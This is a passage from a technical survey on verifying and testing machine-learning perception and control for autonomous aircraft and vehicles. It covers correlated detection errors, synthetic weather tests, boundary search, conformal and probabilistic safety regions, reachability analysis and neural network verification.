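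Theau and Ducoffe score the error in the calculated position, which is closer to the hazard. But they accept errors of up to 1,000 metres, more than three times the distance from the centreline to the edge of the cone at its widest point. They also give an undetected runway a default error of 5,000 metres, so it counts as the same failure as a false position, although it is less dangerous.

A better criterion starts from the event we want to prevent, which here is an aircraft leaving the cone while its display shows valid guidance. A requirement, with invented figures, might be that the sideways error never exceeds a quarter of the cone's half-width for more than 2 seconds without a warning. That limit is 79 metres at the far end of the cone and 3.7 metres at the near end. The requirement also separates silent errors from announced ones and accounts for duration, which no score on single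 images can do.

### Errors that last

EASA points out in its MLEAP report that a score of 95% does not show how the errors in the other 5% are distributed. Suppose a detector looks at ten images a second and misses the runway in 5% of them. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses all ten images in a second is about 1 in 10 trillion. If each miss instead has a 90% chance of being followed by another, and the overall miss rate is still 5%, the chance is about 1 in 50.

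*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, explains where the two patterns come from. An isolated flaw in the network may produce a wrong answer on one frame and a correct one on the next because a single pixel changed. Errors come in runs when the network operates where it had little training data or the task is inherently harder.

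Software that filters successive estimates usually assumes that their errors are independent. If position errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 20 metres, the average of 25 frames has a standard deviation of 4 metres. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the average is 14.4 metres, and adding more frames cannot reduce it below 14.1. Cima and colleagues recommend measuring the average error separately on parts of the operating space, since a good overall average can hide a region where the component performs poorly.

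Fog or a raindrop on the lens stays from one frame to the next, so weather usually causes errors in consecutive frames. Adding new random noise to every frame mostly tests the easier case of isolated errors. In a closed-loop test, the perturbation needs a realistic duration as well as strength.

### How well synthetic weather predicts real weather

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a road scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. It scored each network on 15 synthetic corruptions and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The average synthetic score had a correlation of 0.76 with the real one, where 1 would be perfect. Scores on synthetic and real snow had a correlation of 0.87, but for fog it was only 0.35, and for synthetic brightness changes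 and real night photographs it was 0.27. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better (0.68) than synthetic fog did.

They conclude that synthetic corruptions are, with exceptions, a reliable substitute for real ones when comparing models. That is reasonable for choosing between networks, but not for showing that a network meets a safety requirement. A correlation shows whether the networks that do well on one test also do well on the other. It could be perfect even if every network did far worse in real fog than in synthetic fog. An assurance case needs the actual miss rate, and only real images can confirm that.

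Real images of bad weather are scarce. For drones, *FlyAwareV2* notes that flying in heavy rain or dense fog is impractical. The substitutes have defects. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) reports that rain streaks drawn over photographs ignore the scene's geometry and light and often shift its colours. Generative models can make convincing weather, but *FlyAwareV2* found that they often change the scene, so the labels no longer match. *FogDrive* says that users should validate any result from it on real measurements before applying it to real fog.

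Runway detection has little real data even in good weather. For *LARD*, Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025) labelled 103 frames from videos of real landings and rendered the rest of their images with Google Earth Studio. LARD 2.0 also shows only clear daylight, so its experiments measure sensitivity to the image source, not to weather. The detector trained on all five image sources did best on average.

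Training on rendered images may also make a network more fragile. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024), an image classifier trained on real photographs kept about 70% of its accuracy when the testers added grain, while the same design trained on generated images kept about 12%. Real photographs already contain some noise and blur, which generated ones lack. This might partly explain why grain raised errors so steeply in the table above, since that detector had trained only on rendered runways.

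Synthetic weather is more useful in training. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) found that road-object detectors trained on mixed fog densities did as well, within statistical error, as detectors trained on a third more images at a single density. They recommend training first on synthetic fog, then on real fog.

### Convenient ranges and single tests

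Agnihotri and colleagues used only the third of five severity levels, because earlier work had found the first too weak and the fifth too strong. The middle level separates good networks from bad ones, but it does not correspond to how thick fog gets on any road. For an assurance case, the range of severities should come from field records and extend somewhat past the ODD limit, so that the tests reach the boundary. The levels should be closest together where performance falls fastest, which for the drone detector in fog was near the bottom of the scale.

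The other common shortcut is to test perturbations one at a time. Dario and colleagues tested five corruptions at three severities each, or 15 altered conditions, but there are 1,024 combinations if each corruption can be absent or present at any of the three severities. Moderate changes can cause failure when combined. When Theau and Ducoffe allowed up to 10 degrees of roll and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times the original, a search found a combination that pushed the position error past 1,000 metres for at least half the images.

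The driverless taxi can pass separate tests of two effects of rain and still fail when they occur together. Suppose it is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. On dry asphalt (μ = 0.8), it stops in about 12 metres. In a test of wet asphalt alone (μ = 0.4), it stops in 25 metres. In a test of rain on the camera alone, detection is delayed by one second, which adds 14 metres to the dry figure, so it stops in 26 metres. It passes both tests. Real rain wets the road and delays detection at the same time, so the taxi needs 38 metres and cannot stop before reaching the pedestrian.

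## Finding the boundary by testing

A vehicle can pass a separate test for each condition and still fail when conditions combine, as the taxi in the rain did. Testers therefore have to look for the boundary among combinations of conditions, and there are too many to try them all.

### The cost of a full grid

Suppose that six parameters matter to the runway detector: distance, sideways angle, descent angle, roll, haze and the height of the sun. With five levels of each, the grid has 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. One passed test in a cell shows little, because an unreliable detector also passes most of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in a cell is below 1%, testers need n tests without a failure, where n is large enough that a detector with a 1% failure rate would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

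0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest such n is 299, so the whole grid takes about 4.7 million tests. At five minutes per test, a realistic time for one simulated drive, a single computer would need about 44 years. Requiring 999 successes in 1,000 would take ten times as long.

The grid could still miss failures. If the true failure rate were 1% in every cell, about 770 cells would pass by luck. The grid also has no tests between its levels, so it could miss a failure that occurs only at one sun height.

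Most of these tests would add little information, because the detector almost always succeeds in clear air at close range and almost always fails in dense fog at long range. Adaptive methods use the results so far to choose the next test, so they run most of their tests near the boundary.

### Choosing the next test

When only one parameter varies, a tester can find the boundary by bisection. Suppose the detector works at 280 metres in a certain haze, fails at 6,000 metres, and only gets worse with distance. The tester tries the middle of the range, then the middle of whichever half contains the change from working to failing, and so on. Ten tests locate the boundary to within 6 metres.

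With six parameters the edge is a surface, and repeated tests at one point may give different results. Testers then often fit a surrogate, a cheap model that predicts the outcome of tests they have not run. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction for every point and a measure of uncertainty that grows with distance from the points already tested. The work proceeds in a loop:

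1. Run a few simulations spread across the whole range of conditions.
2. Fit the surrogate to the results.
3. Find the point where the surrogate is least sure of the outcome.
4. Run the real simulation there, add the result and return to step 2.

If the surrogate gives three candidate points failure chances of 2%, 48% and 97%, the tester runs the second, because either result there will change the surrogate's estimates. A tester who follows only this rule may keep refining one edge and never visit a separate area of failure. To avoid this, *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) combines several selection rules, some that search the whole space for failures and others that refine the edges already found. The paper applies the approach to a neural network that detects runways in simulated images.

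The same method estimates how often failures would occur in use, by importance sampling. The tester samples dangerous conditions more often than they occur and gives those results less weight to compensate. Suppose fog is present in 1% of real approaches but in half of 1,000 simulated ones. Each foggy result then has a weight of 1/50. If the detector fails on 10 of the 500 foggy approaches and on none of the others, the 10 failures count as 0.2 failures in 1,000 approaches, an estimated rate of 1 in 5,000.

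Another way to find the boundary is to collect pairs of nearly identical cases with opposite outcomes. DeepJanus, which Vincenzo Riccio and Paolo Tonella published in 2020, evolves such pairs, and a developer can interpolate between them to approximate the safe region. Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* that DeepJanus tests the component alone, although only a test of the whole vehicle can show whether an error is dangerous. They add that isolated failures occur even in mostly safe conditions, so a safe case and an unsafe case can lie side by side far from the boundary.

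### A search over scenarios and component errors

Sharifi and colleagues built MLCSHE, a method that looks for dangerous combinations of a driving scenario and a component's behaviour. It considers both because the same mistake can be harmless in one scene and dangerous in another. For example, if a car's detector mistakes an animal on the road for a pedestrian, the mistake is harmless because the car stops in either case.

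During each simulation, the search replaces the detector's output with an invented sequence, such as a pedestrian who appears at the left of the image and moves to the right, so the method doesn't test a particular detector. Seven parameters describe the scenario, including the road's curve, the weather and the density of pedestrians. Eleven describe each invented obstacle: its label, its start and end times, and four coordinates for the box around it at each of those times. With up to two obstacles, there are 29 parameters. The search sets only the first and last box and interpolates between them, because in early trials freely chosen boxes jumped about unrealistically.

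MLCSHE divides this space into two smaller searches that cooperate:

1. It starts with ten random scenarios and ten random output sequences.
2. It simulates every pairing and records whether the car broke the safety requirement.
3. It scores each pairing by its closeness to the boundary, and gives each scenario and each sequence the score of its best pairing.
4. It keeps an archive of up to three scenarios and three sequences, made up of the best one and random others that differ enough from it and from each other.
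5. It breeds new scenarios and sequences by recombining and altering the better ones, and simulates them with partners from the archives.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the budget runs out, then returns the distinct pairings closest to the boundary.

The score depends on how the method defines the boundary. Sharifi and colleagues call a region unsafe if more than a chosen share p* of its cases break the requirement, and they place the boundary where the share equals p*. They do not assume a sharp line between safe and unsafe conditions because pedestrians in the simulator move at random and small changes in the detector's output can produce large changes in the planning software's behavior.

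To estimate that share at a given point, the method counts the unsafe results among the tests in its neighbourhood and calculates a confidence interval from L to U. The score is

max(|U − p*|, |L − p*|) / max(p*, 1 − p*)

and lower is better. Suppose p* is 10%, and 2 of the 20 tests around a point were unsafe. The 95% interval runs from about 3% to 30%, so the score is 0.22. If 20 of 200 tests were unsafe, the share would be the same but the interval would run from about 7% to 15%, and the score would fall to 0.05. A point therefore scores well only if it is near the boundary and the search has run enough tests around it to show this.

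### The driving case study

Sharifi and colleagues tried the method on Pylot, an open-source automated driving system, in the CARLA driving simulator. They required the car to stay at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle in front and set p* to 10%. They compared MLCSHE with random search and with an ordinary genetic algorithm, which evolves the scenario and output sequence together as one list of parameters. Each method ran ten times, with 1,300 simulations per run. The experiments took more than 1,800 hours of computing.

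They counted the distinct boundary points each method found, for several limits on the score. They treated two points as distinct if they were more than a tenth of the largest possible distance apart.

| Score below | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 37.2 | 39.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 66.7 | 166.8 |
| 0.15 | 5.1 | 82.8 | 247.5 |
| 0.20 | 19.0 | 94.1 | 315.4 |

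No method found a point with a score below 0.01. Finding one with 95% intervals would take more than 4,000 tests around a single point, over three times the whole budget. The genetic algorithm did best at 0.03 because it concentrated its tests in a few places, which gave narrow intervals there but covered little of the boundary. At 0.05, the small difference between the genetic algorithm and MLCSHE was not statistically significant.

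Results at the two loosest limits deserve less weight because a point can count as a boundary point there even if no test near it has failed. When all ten tests around a point are safe, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0 to 28%, which gives a score just under 0.20. Such points cannot qualify at a limit of 0.10, where MLCSHE still found 2.5 times as many points as the genetic algorithm. It also found more points, 17.9 to 8.0, when points had to be three times as far apart to count as distinct.

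The result is good evidence that splitting the search helps, at least for one driving system in one simulator's city streets. It doesn't show how much of the boundary MLCSHE found, because nobody knows the boundary's full extent and the method was still finding new points when its budget ran out.

### From boundary points to a region with a stated risk

A list of boundary points doesn't settle whether a new combination of conditions is safe. For that, testers need a rule that covers the whole space. Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers*, build one from a classifier, here a second model that predicts from the conditions whether the outcome will be safe. The classifier gives each case x a score f(x), and they add an adjustable threshold ρ:

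x is inside the region if f(x) + ρ < 0

Raising ρ shrinks the region. To choose ρ, the tester draws a calibration set of n cases that were not used to train the classifier and finds out whether each is safe. Each unsafe case lies exactly on the region's edge at one value of ρ. The tester sets ρ to the r-th largest of these values, so at most r − 1 of the unsafe calibration cases remain inside the region.

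The number r has to satisfy

Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, summed over i from 0 to r − 1

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. The sum is the chance of drawing fewer than r bad cases out of n when each is bad with probability ε. If the condition holds, then with confidence of at least 1 − δ,

Pr(x is unsafe and x is inside the region) ≤ ε

Suppose ε and δ are both 5%, and a tester draws 93 simulated approaches in light haze. The classifier uses only distance and predicts that the detector works below 5,200 metres. The detector misses the runway on four approaches, at 4,600, 4,900, 5,100 and 5,500 metres. The values of ρ that would move the region's edge to these distances are 600, 300, 100 and −300. With 93 cases the condition allows r = 2, so ρ is the second-largest value, 300. The region then ends at 4,900 metres and still contains the miss at 4,600. With 59 cases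 and the same four misses, the condition would allow only r = 1, and the region would end at 4,600 metres.

For ε = 1%, δ = 5% and r = 1, the formula gives n = 299, the same number as for a single cell of the grid. The calibration set can be this small because the guarantee covers only the average over the whole region, not each combination of conditions separately.

The size of the region depends heavily on the classifier. Carlevaro and colleagues simulated platoons, lines of vehicles that follow each other closely under automatic control, and recorded whether the vehicles collided when the leader braked. For ε = 1% they used 10,320 calibration cases, which corresponds to a δ of one in a million. Regions based on logistic regression contained about 5,400 of the collision-free calibration cases, and those based on support vector machines contained between 825 and 2,361. *Exact characterization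 of ε-Safe Decision Regions for exponential family distributions* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the region's shape when the data follow certain standard distributions, including the bell curve, and proposes an approximation for other data.

The platooning results also raise a doubt, because the measured collision rate was 2% or more in 15 of the 27 settings tested at ε = 1%. An unlucky calibration set is not a plausible explanation when δ is one in a million, and the 2023 paper gives no other explanation.

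Trying several classifiers and keeping the best also lowers the confidence. A tester who compares m candidates on the same calibration set has to multiply δ by m. With nine candidates and a δ of 5%, the confidence falls from 95% to 55%.

### Conformal safety regions

Conformal prediction sets the threshold by rank. A tester scores each of n calibration cases by how badly the model's answer fits the truth. If a new case comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1 scores. The chance that it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score is therefore k/(n + 1). *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) uses this lemma to keep robots clear of pedestrians. With 99 calibration cases, the new score is at or below the 95th smallest 95% of the time. This requires no assumption about how the network works, only that the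 order in which the cases were drawn carries no information.

For a classifier, the tester keeps every label whose score is at or below the threshold, which may leave "safe", "unsafe", both or neither. *Conformal Predictions for Probabilistically Robust Scalable Machine Learning Classification* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2024) defines the conformal safety region as the set of inputs for which "safe" is the only label kept. An unsafe input can fall inside the region only if its true label was dropped, which happens with probability at most ε. This guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, but the tester will more often keep both labels, which makes the region smaller.

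This method has no separate δ. *The Penalized Inverse Probability Measure for Conformal Classification* (2024) explains that the guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets a tester might have drawn. With 99 cases and an ε of 5%, about 44% of those sets would give a true error rate above 5%, and about 1 in 20 would give one above 9%. The 2023 method is stricter, to protect against drawing one of these unlucky sets. With 99 cases and a δ of 5%, it allows only one unsafe calibration case inside the region, whereas the conformal method leaves four of the 99 scores above its threshold.

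The average can also hide a difference between the error rates on safe and unsafe inputs, and the rate on unsafe inputs matters most for a safety case. When Carlevaro and colleagues used conformal prediction to detect hidden channels in network traffic, the overall error stayed within ε for all three classifiers, but for one of them the gap between the error rates on the two classes widened as ε grew.

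### Unsafe and inside, or unsafe if inside

The theorems of 2023 and 2024 bound the same quantity, the joint probability that a case is unsafe and lies inside the region. An operator who has just entered the region needs a different one, the conditional probability that a case is unsafe given that it is inside. The two are related by

Pr(unsafe | inside) = Pr(unsafe and inside) / Pr(inside)

If 60% of approaches fall inside the region, a joint bound of 5% allows up to 8.3% of the approaches inside it to fail. The joint bound can even be met without excluding anything, because the 2023 method returns the entire space as the safety region if fewer than r calibration cases are unsafe. A detector that fails on 1% of approaches in every part of the space would usually pass this way at ε = 5%, and the tester would learn nothing about where it fails.

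The joint and conditional probabilities are easy to confuse. The 2023 paper gives the joint formula but in one sentence describes it as conditional. *Safe and Efficient Social Navigation through Explainable Safety Regions* (Toscano-Duran, Gonzalez-Diaz and colleagues, 2025) writes the guarantee as a conditional probability and cites the 2023 theorem for it.

This matters in their own results. They simulated 10,000 runs in which 20 small robots cross each other's paths, and built regions meant to contain collision-free runs, with ε = 10%. Their reported rates imply that about 40% of runs had a collision. The conformal region included 16.9% of the collision runs and 84.1% of the collision-free runs. About 7% of all runs were therefore inside the region and had a collision, which is within the bound. But about 12% of the runs inside the region had a collision, which breaks the bound as they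 wrote it. For the region built with the 2023 method, the figures are about 5% and 10%. That region excluded more of the collision runs, but also a quarter of the safe ones.

These regions also can describe a run only after it has ended, because their inputs measure how evenly the robots were spread out throughout the run. Toscano-Duran and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a version that works in advance to future work.

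A tester can measure the conditional failure rate directly by fixing the region, then drawing fresh cases only from inside it. If 299 such cases produce no failure, the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.

### Pockets of failure inside the region

A region can meet any of these bounds and still contain a small pocket where the component always fails. Suppose the runway detector fails whenever the low sun lines up with a wet runway, and this happens on 1 approach in 1,000. A random sample of 299 approaches would miss the pocket about 74% of the time. Adaptive search may do no better if it concentrates on an edge it has already found. Testers usually address this by spreading some of their tests over the whole space and adding scenarios that experts consider dangerous, but they can still miss pockets.

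### The simulator and the sampling distribution

Nearly all the tests in this section ran in simulators, so the boundary they found applies to the simulated vehicle and world. Such results can change a lot with the source of the images. Bougacha and colleagues' detector, for example, did well on images from one simulator and poorly on those from other sources. *Bayesian Safety Validation* suggests flying a representative sample of the points that are safe to fly and comparing the real outputs with the simulated ones. This checks the interior of the region much better than the edge, where a test pilot would not want to rely on the detector.

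Carlevaro and colleagues stressed in 2023 that the statistical guarantee holds only for the distribution that the calibration cases came from. Their platooning cases cover speeds from 10 to 90 km/h and gaps of 4 to 9 metres, so the bound applies to that mixture, not to the speeds and gaps that drivers choose on a particular motorway. The joint probability changes with the mixture, just as the runway detector's overall miss rate rose at the foggy coastal airport.

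The remedy is to draw the calibration set from the operational profile of the intended use, and to draw a new one for each new place. The classifier can stay the same, because its training data can come from a different distribution. Testers also can't reuse the results of an adaptive search for calibration, because the search deliberately selects points near the boundary.

### Movement of the edge after retraining

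Sharifi and colleagues note that when developers retrain a component, the boundary found for the old version is no longer valid and they have to repeat the whole search. MLCSHE avoids part of this problem because it maps which errors are dangerous in which scenarios, regardless of which network makes them. A runtime monitor could therefore use the same map with a later detector. But the map still depends on the rest of the vehicle. A new planning module might brake for a falsely detected pedestrian that the old one ignored, which would move the boundary even if the detector stayed the same.

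Another remedy is to keep updating the written limits during service. *Online Identification of Operational Design Domains of Automated Driving System Features* (Salvi, Weiß and Trapp, 2024) proposes a method that learns from data the conditions in which a driving feature meets its requirements, then helps engineers write and revise the ODD in human-readable terms. In a case study of a lane-change assistant, the paper reports a 55% improvement in scalability, which allowed the feature to be used in a broader ODD. Any such extension needs calibration cases from the added conditions, because the earlier cases came from inside the old limits.

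## Proving a region safe by calculation

Testing always leaves gaps between the cases tried, and the system can fail in one of them. A proof covers every point in a region, but it applies to a mathematical model of the vehicle, its sensors and the disturbances, so someone also has to show that the model matches the real system.

### A landing worked out by hand

Suppose the runway detector feeds an autopilot, which corrects the aircraft's sideways offset from the centreline once a second. The offset is e metres. The detector reports e + v, where v is its error, and the autopilot removes a fifth of the reported offset. Gusts move the aircraft by w metres in the same second. One second later the offset is

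e(next) = e − 0.2(e + v) + w = 0.8e − 0.2v + w

Suppose also, with invented figures, that the detector is never wrong by more than 1 metre and that a gust never moves the aircraft by more than 0.3 metres in a second. In the worst case the error and the gust push the same way:

|e(next)| ≤ 0.8|e| + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 = 0.8|e| + 0.5

If the offset is 2.5 metres, the right-hand side is also 2.5, and for any smaller offset it is less than 2.5. An aircraft that starts within 2.5 metres of the centreline therefore stays within 2.5 metres, whatever sequence of permitted errors and gusts it meets.

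The band from −2.5 to 2.5 is an invariant set, a set of states that the vehicle cannot leave once it is inside. If f gives the next state, a set S is invariant when

x ∈ S ⇒ f(x, v, w) ∈ S, for every permitted v and w

For safety, S must also lie within the vehicle's limits. Suppose the limit is 5 metres on each side. For a largest error V and a largest gust effect W, the same sum gives an invariant band of V + 5W metres on each side, so the limit holds if V + 5W ≤ 5. With a largest gust effect of 0.3 metres, the autopilot can tolerate a perception error of up to 3.5 metres. If fog increases the error to 4 metres, the system is outside the safety region, because the offset could then grow towards 5.5 metres.

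The inequality also shows how the two conditions trade off. Fog that causes 3-metre errors is inside the region when gusts stay below 0.3 metres, but outside it when they reach 0.6 metres.

### Limited time, recovery and margins

Invariance covers unlimited time, but a patch of fog may last only a few seconds. For a limited time, engineers calculate reachable sets, which contain every state the vehicle could be in after each step:

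X(k+1) = { f(x, v, w) : x ∈ X(k), v and w permitted }

Suppose the aircraft is 2.5 metres off the centreline when it enters fog that raises the error bound to 4 metres. The reachable offset grows to 3.1 metres after one second and 3.6 after two, and first passes the 5-metre limit after nine. Eight seconds of fog cannot take the aircraft past the limit, even with the worst gusts throughout, which leaves time to notice the problem and abandon the approach. A single bad reading does even less harm, because from 2.5 metres it would take an error of 13.5 metres to bring the offset to 5.

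A third kind of set, the region of attraction, consists of the starting states from which the vehicle returns to its target and settles there, or close to it if disturbances persist. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step. In the example, e² works because each step multiplies it by 0.64 when there is no disturbance. The equation wrongly predicts that the aircraft would recover from any offset, even 500 metres. At some distance the runway leaves the camera's view, and recovering from 500 metres would require the aircraft to move 100 metres sideways in the first second, which no real aircraft can do.

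A barrier function h measures the margin that remains. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge. In the example h = 5 − |e|, and the worst case gives

h(next) ≥ 0.8h + 0.7 − 0.2V

As long as V is at most 3.5, the margin shrinks by at most a fifth each second, so it never falls below zero. For a vehicle that moves continuously, the condition is dh/dt ≥ −κ(h), where κ is an increasing function with κ(0) = 0. The closer the vehicle gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach it.

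As Yun and Azizan (2025) explain in *ATOM-CBF*, a control barrier function requires only that some action satisfying this condition exists in every safe state. The set is then control invariant, but it may not be invariant under a learned controller, which may choose a different action. To enforce the condition, engineers can add a safety filter that passes each of the network's commands if it meets the condition and otherwise substitutes the nearest command that does. The proof then concerns the filter and the vehicle's equations, so the size of the controller no longer matters.

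### Bounding what a network can output

To prove something about a network, a verifier has to find the range of the network's outputs over a set of inputs. Most neurons in these networks compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs. A neuron is easy to handle if z keeps the same sign over the whole input set, because its output is then linear. Otherwise the verifier has to consider two cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

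The standard test case is collision avoidance. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced the verifier Reluplex and tried it on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. The networks compress large advice tables, as the networks in PYCASX do. Each has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its direction, and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. One property was that a network must never report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved some properties, found inputs that violated others and ran out of time on a few.

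These proofs concern one answer at a time. They do not show that two aircraft stay apart, which also depends on how the aircraft move and how the pilot or autopilot responds to each piece of advice.

Faster verifiers are approximate. For each ReLU neuron whose input z could be negative or positive, they bound the output between two straight lines and carry these bounds through the layers. If z lies between −1 and 3, the upper line is 0.75(z + 1), which gives 0.75 at z = 0, although the true output is 0. This slack accumulates from layer to layer, so the verifier may fail to prove a true property, but it will not certify a false one unless its code or arithmetic contains errors.

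Verifiers have since handled much larger networks. Their annual competition, which began in 2020, has included image classifiers with millions of parameters. Each query usually covers only a small norm ball around one image, so it excludes changes of viewpoint.

*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) runs a verifier while the vehicle is moving. In the main example, a network estimates a taxiing aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its heading, from simulator images reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. An attacker may change each pixel by up to a set amount. At every step, a verifier called CROWN calculates the range of estimates that such changes could produce, and the program widens the range by the network's ordinary error. A safety filter then chooses a steering command that accounts for every position in that range.

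The filter kept the simulated aircraft on the runway during an attack that had steered it off without the filter, and did the same in all 100,000 simulated variations of the run. Each step took about 0.03 seconds, well within the 0.1 seconds available. The images contain 128 numbers, about 6,000 times fewer than Daedalean's. CROWN's running time grows only polynomially with the number of layers and neurons, but the filter's safe set comes from a table calculated in advance over a grid of states, and that table grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the three variables of the taxiing example need a million entries, and the 12 variables of a drone's full motion would need 10²⁴.

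The verifier shows that estimates from similar images lie close together, not that they are right. The ordinary error used to widen the range still has to be measured.

### Writing the camera into the proof

The hand calculation assumed a largest perception error of 1 metre. One way to prove such a bound is to write down exactly how the camera forms its image. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023) did this for a runway in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*. They treat the runway as two straight edges and the camera as an ideal pinhole, so geometry determines which pixels the edges cover from any position. They write that geometry as a neural network with hand-set weights, which lets them apply the tools for bounding networks to the camera model.

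The method works as follows:

1. Divide the possible aircraft positions into small regions.
2. For each region, calculate every pixel that a runway edge could cover from anywhere inside it.
3. When an image arrives, erase all other pixels, once for each region.
4. Check which of the filtered images contains lines at the angles and distances that its region allows. The aircraft is in that region.
5. Let a trained network estimate the position. If its estimate falls outside the region, use the region's centre instead.

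The error is then at most 4Lδ, where δ is the half-width of a region in image coordinates and L is the largest change in position that a unit change in those coordinates can represent. L grows with distance. At 6,000 metres, one pixel of a LARD 2.0 image spans about 6 metres of runway width, so this kind of bound is much looser there than near touchdown.

The proof assumes that nothing else in the picture looks like a runway and that no stray pixels fall close to the runway's edges. A parallel runway violates the first assumption, and tyre marks or glare along an edge could violate the second. The model only adds pixels to a complete runway, so it also does not cover fog that hides part of an edge.

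Santa Cruz and Shoukry tested the method on a model runway 0.3 metres long, using a 640-by-480-pixel event camera, which records changes in brightness. Their 27 regions covered heights of 0.8 to 1 metre, distances of 1.6 to 1.8 metres and a small range of pitch. Each region took about 20 minutes to prepare on a laptop processor, or 9 hours in all. They fixed the sideways offset at zero and did not model yaw or roll. Dividing each of those three variables into three would raise the count to 729 regions and the computing time to about ten days, for the same 20-centimetre block of space. The exact model is convincing within its assumptions, but the space tested is far smaller than an approach cone nearly 6 kilometres long.

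### Error bounds taken from data

The alternative is to leave the camera out of the equations and measure how wrong the network is, as in the hand calculation, where the detector's output is e + v. Its weakness is that a single bound has to cover the worst error in any state, although perception is often much better in some states than in others.

Suppose the detector's error is at most 1 metre when the aircraft is within 3 metres of the centreline, and at most 3 metres when it is farther out. A proof with one bound for all positions must use 3 metres, which gives an invariant band of 4.5 metres. A proof with a separate bound for each region shows that an aircraft that starts within 2.5 metres of the centreline stays within that distance, so it never reaches the positions where the error can reach 3 metres.

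*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) calculates such bounds from recorded runs. A search algorithm divides the states into box-shaped regions. For each region, the method takes the largest perception error in that region from each run that passed through it. Conformal calibration turns these values into a bound that a new run will exceed with probability at most αᵢ. The αᵢ add up to 5%, so all the bounds hold throughout a run with probability at least 95%. The method then calculates reachable sets as if the bounds were certain, so a run stays within those sets with probability at least 95%.

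The first test was Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from 400-by-600-pixel images, and a controller with two layers of 16 neurons sets the thrust. With seven regions, the reachable sets over 90 steps had a total width of 4.36, against 5.51 for the best existing method, which varies the bound with time instead of position. The calculation took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the time-based method.

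The second test used a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that takes one corner using laser range readings. Its perception is learned, but its controller is a simple rule that steers fully left or fully right. Whenever the reachable set includes some states where the rule steers left and others where it steers right, the calculation must follow both branches, and the branches multiply. Geng and colleagues merge similar branches into one larger set to keep their number below a limit.

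| Most branches kept | Computing time | Proven distance from the walls |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 49 hours | 9.0 cm |
| 50 | 74 hours | 19.9 cm |
| 100 | 109 hours | 21.0 cm |
| 300 | 213 hours | 21.0 cm |
| 500 | 336 hours | 21.0 cm |

The calculation covers five seconds of driving. The car comes closest to a wall just after the corner, before there are many branches, so the extra hours spent going beyond the first 100 branches did not improve the result that matters for safety. The gain over the time-based method was also small here, about 1 centimetre.

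The guarantee is narrower than the word "verification" suggests. The model of the car has no wheel slip, and neither test includes a disturbance to the vehicle's motion. The calibration runs must come from the same controller that the proof covers, because a different controller would visit different states. Geng and colleagues blurred the Mountain Car images to imitate a degraded camera that the network had not trained on. They blurred both the calibration and test runs, so the bounds account for that blur but not a worse one.

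A 95% guarantee per run is also far from what aviation needs. To bound the error on all but one run in a million, conformal calibration needs at least 999,999 recorded runs, even with a single region. If nine regions split that one-in-a-million allowance equally, each needs about nine million runs.

### Controllers trained together with their region

The methods so far take a finished controller and look for the region in which it is safe. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, train the controller and enlarge its region in the same process. They start from a proof. For a simplified linear model of the vehicle, s(next) = As, where s is the state and A already includes a simple linear controller, they find a matrix P such that

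AᵀPA − P is negative definite

The quantity sᵀPs then falls at every step, so it is a Lyapunov function. The ellipsoid of states with sᵀPs ≤ 1 is invariant, and every state in it returns to the target. In the landing example the matrices are single numbers. A is 0.8, P could be 1/25, and the ellipsoid is the band within 5 metres of the centreline.

The network takes over from there:

1. Train a neural controller on simulated runs that start inside the ellipsoid.
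2. Simulate new runs with random starting states and disturbances. If any run breaks a limit, add it to the training set and train again.
3. When a fresh set of runs shows no violation, stretch the ellipsoid along one axis and return to step 1.
4. If training fails for the larger region, return to the last controller that passed and leave that axis at its last successful length.

The final region for a cart balancing a pole was 6.14 times as large as the one the linear proof certified, and for a drone it was 224 times as large. The cart has 4 state variables and the drone has 12, so if the ratios measure volume, both correspond to a region about 57% longer along each axis on average.

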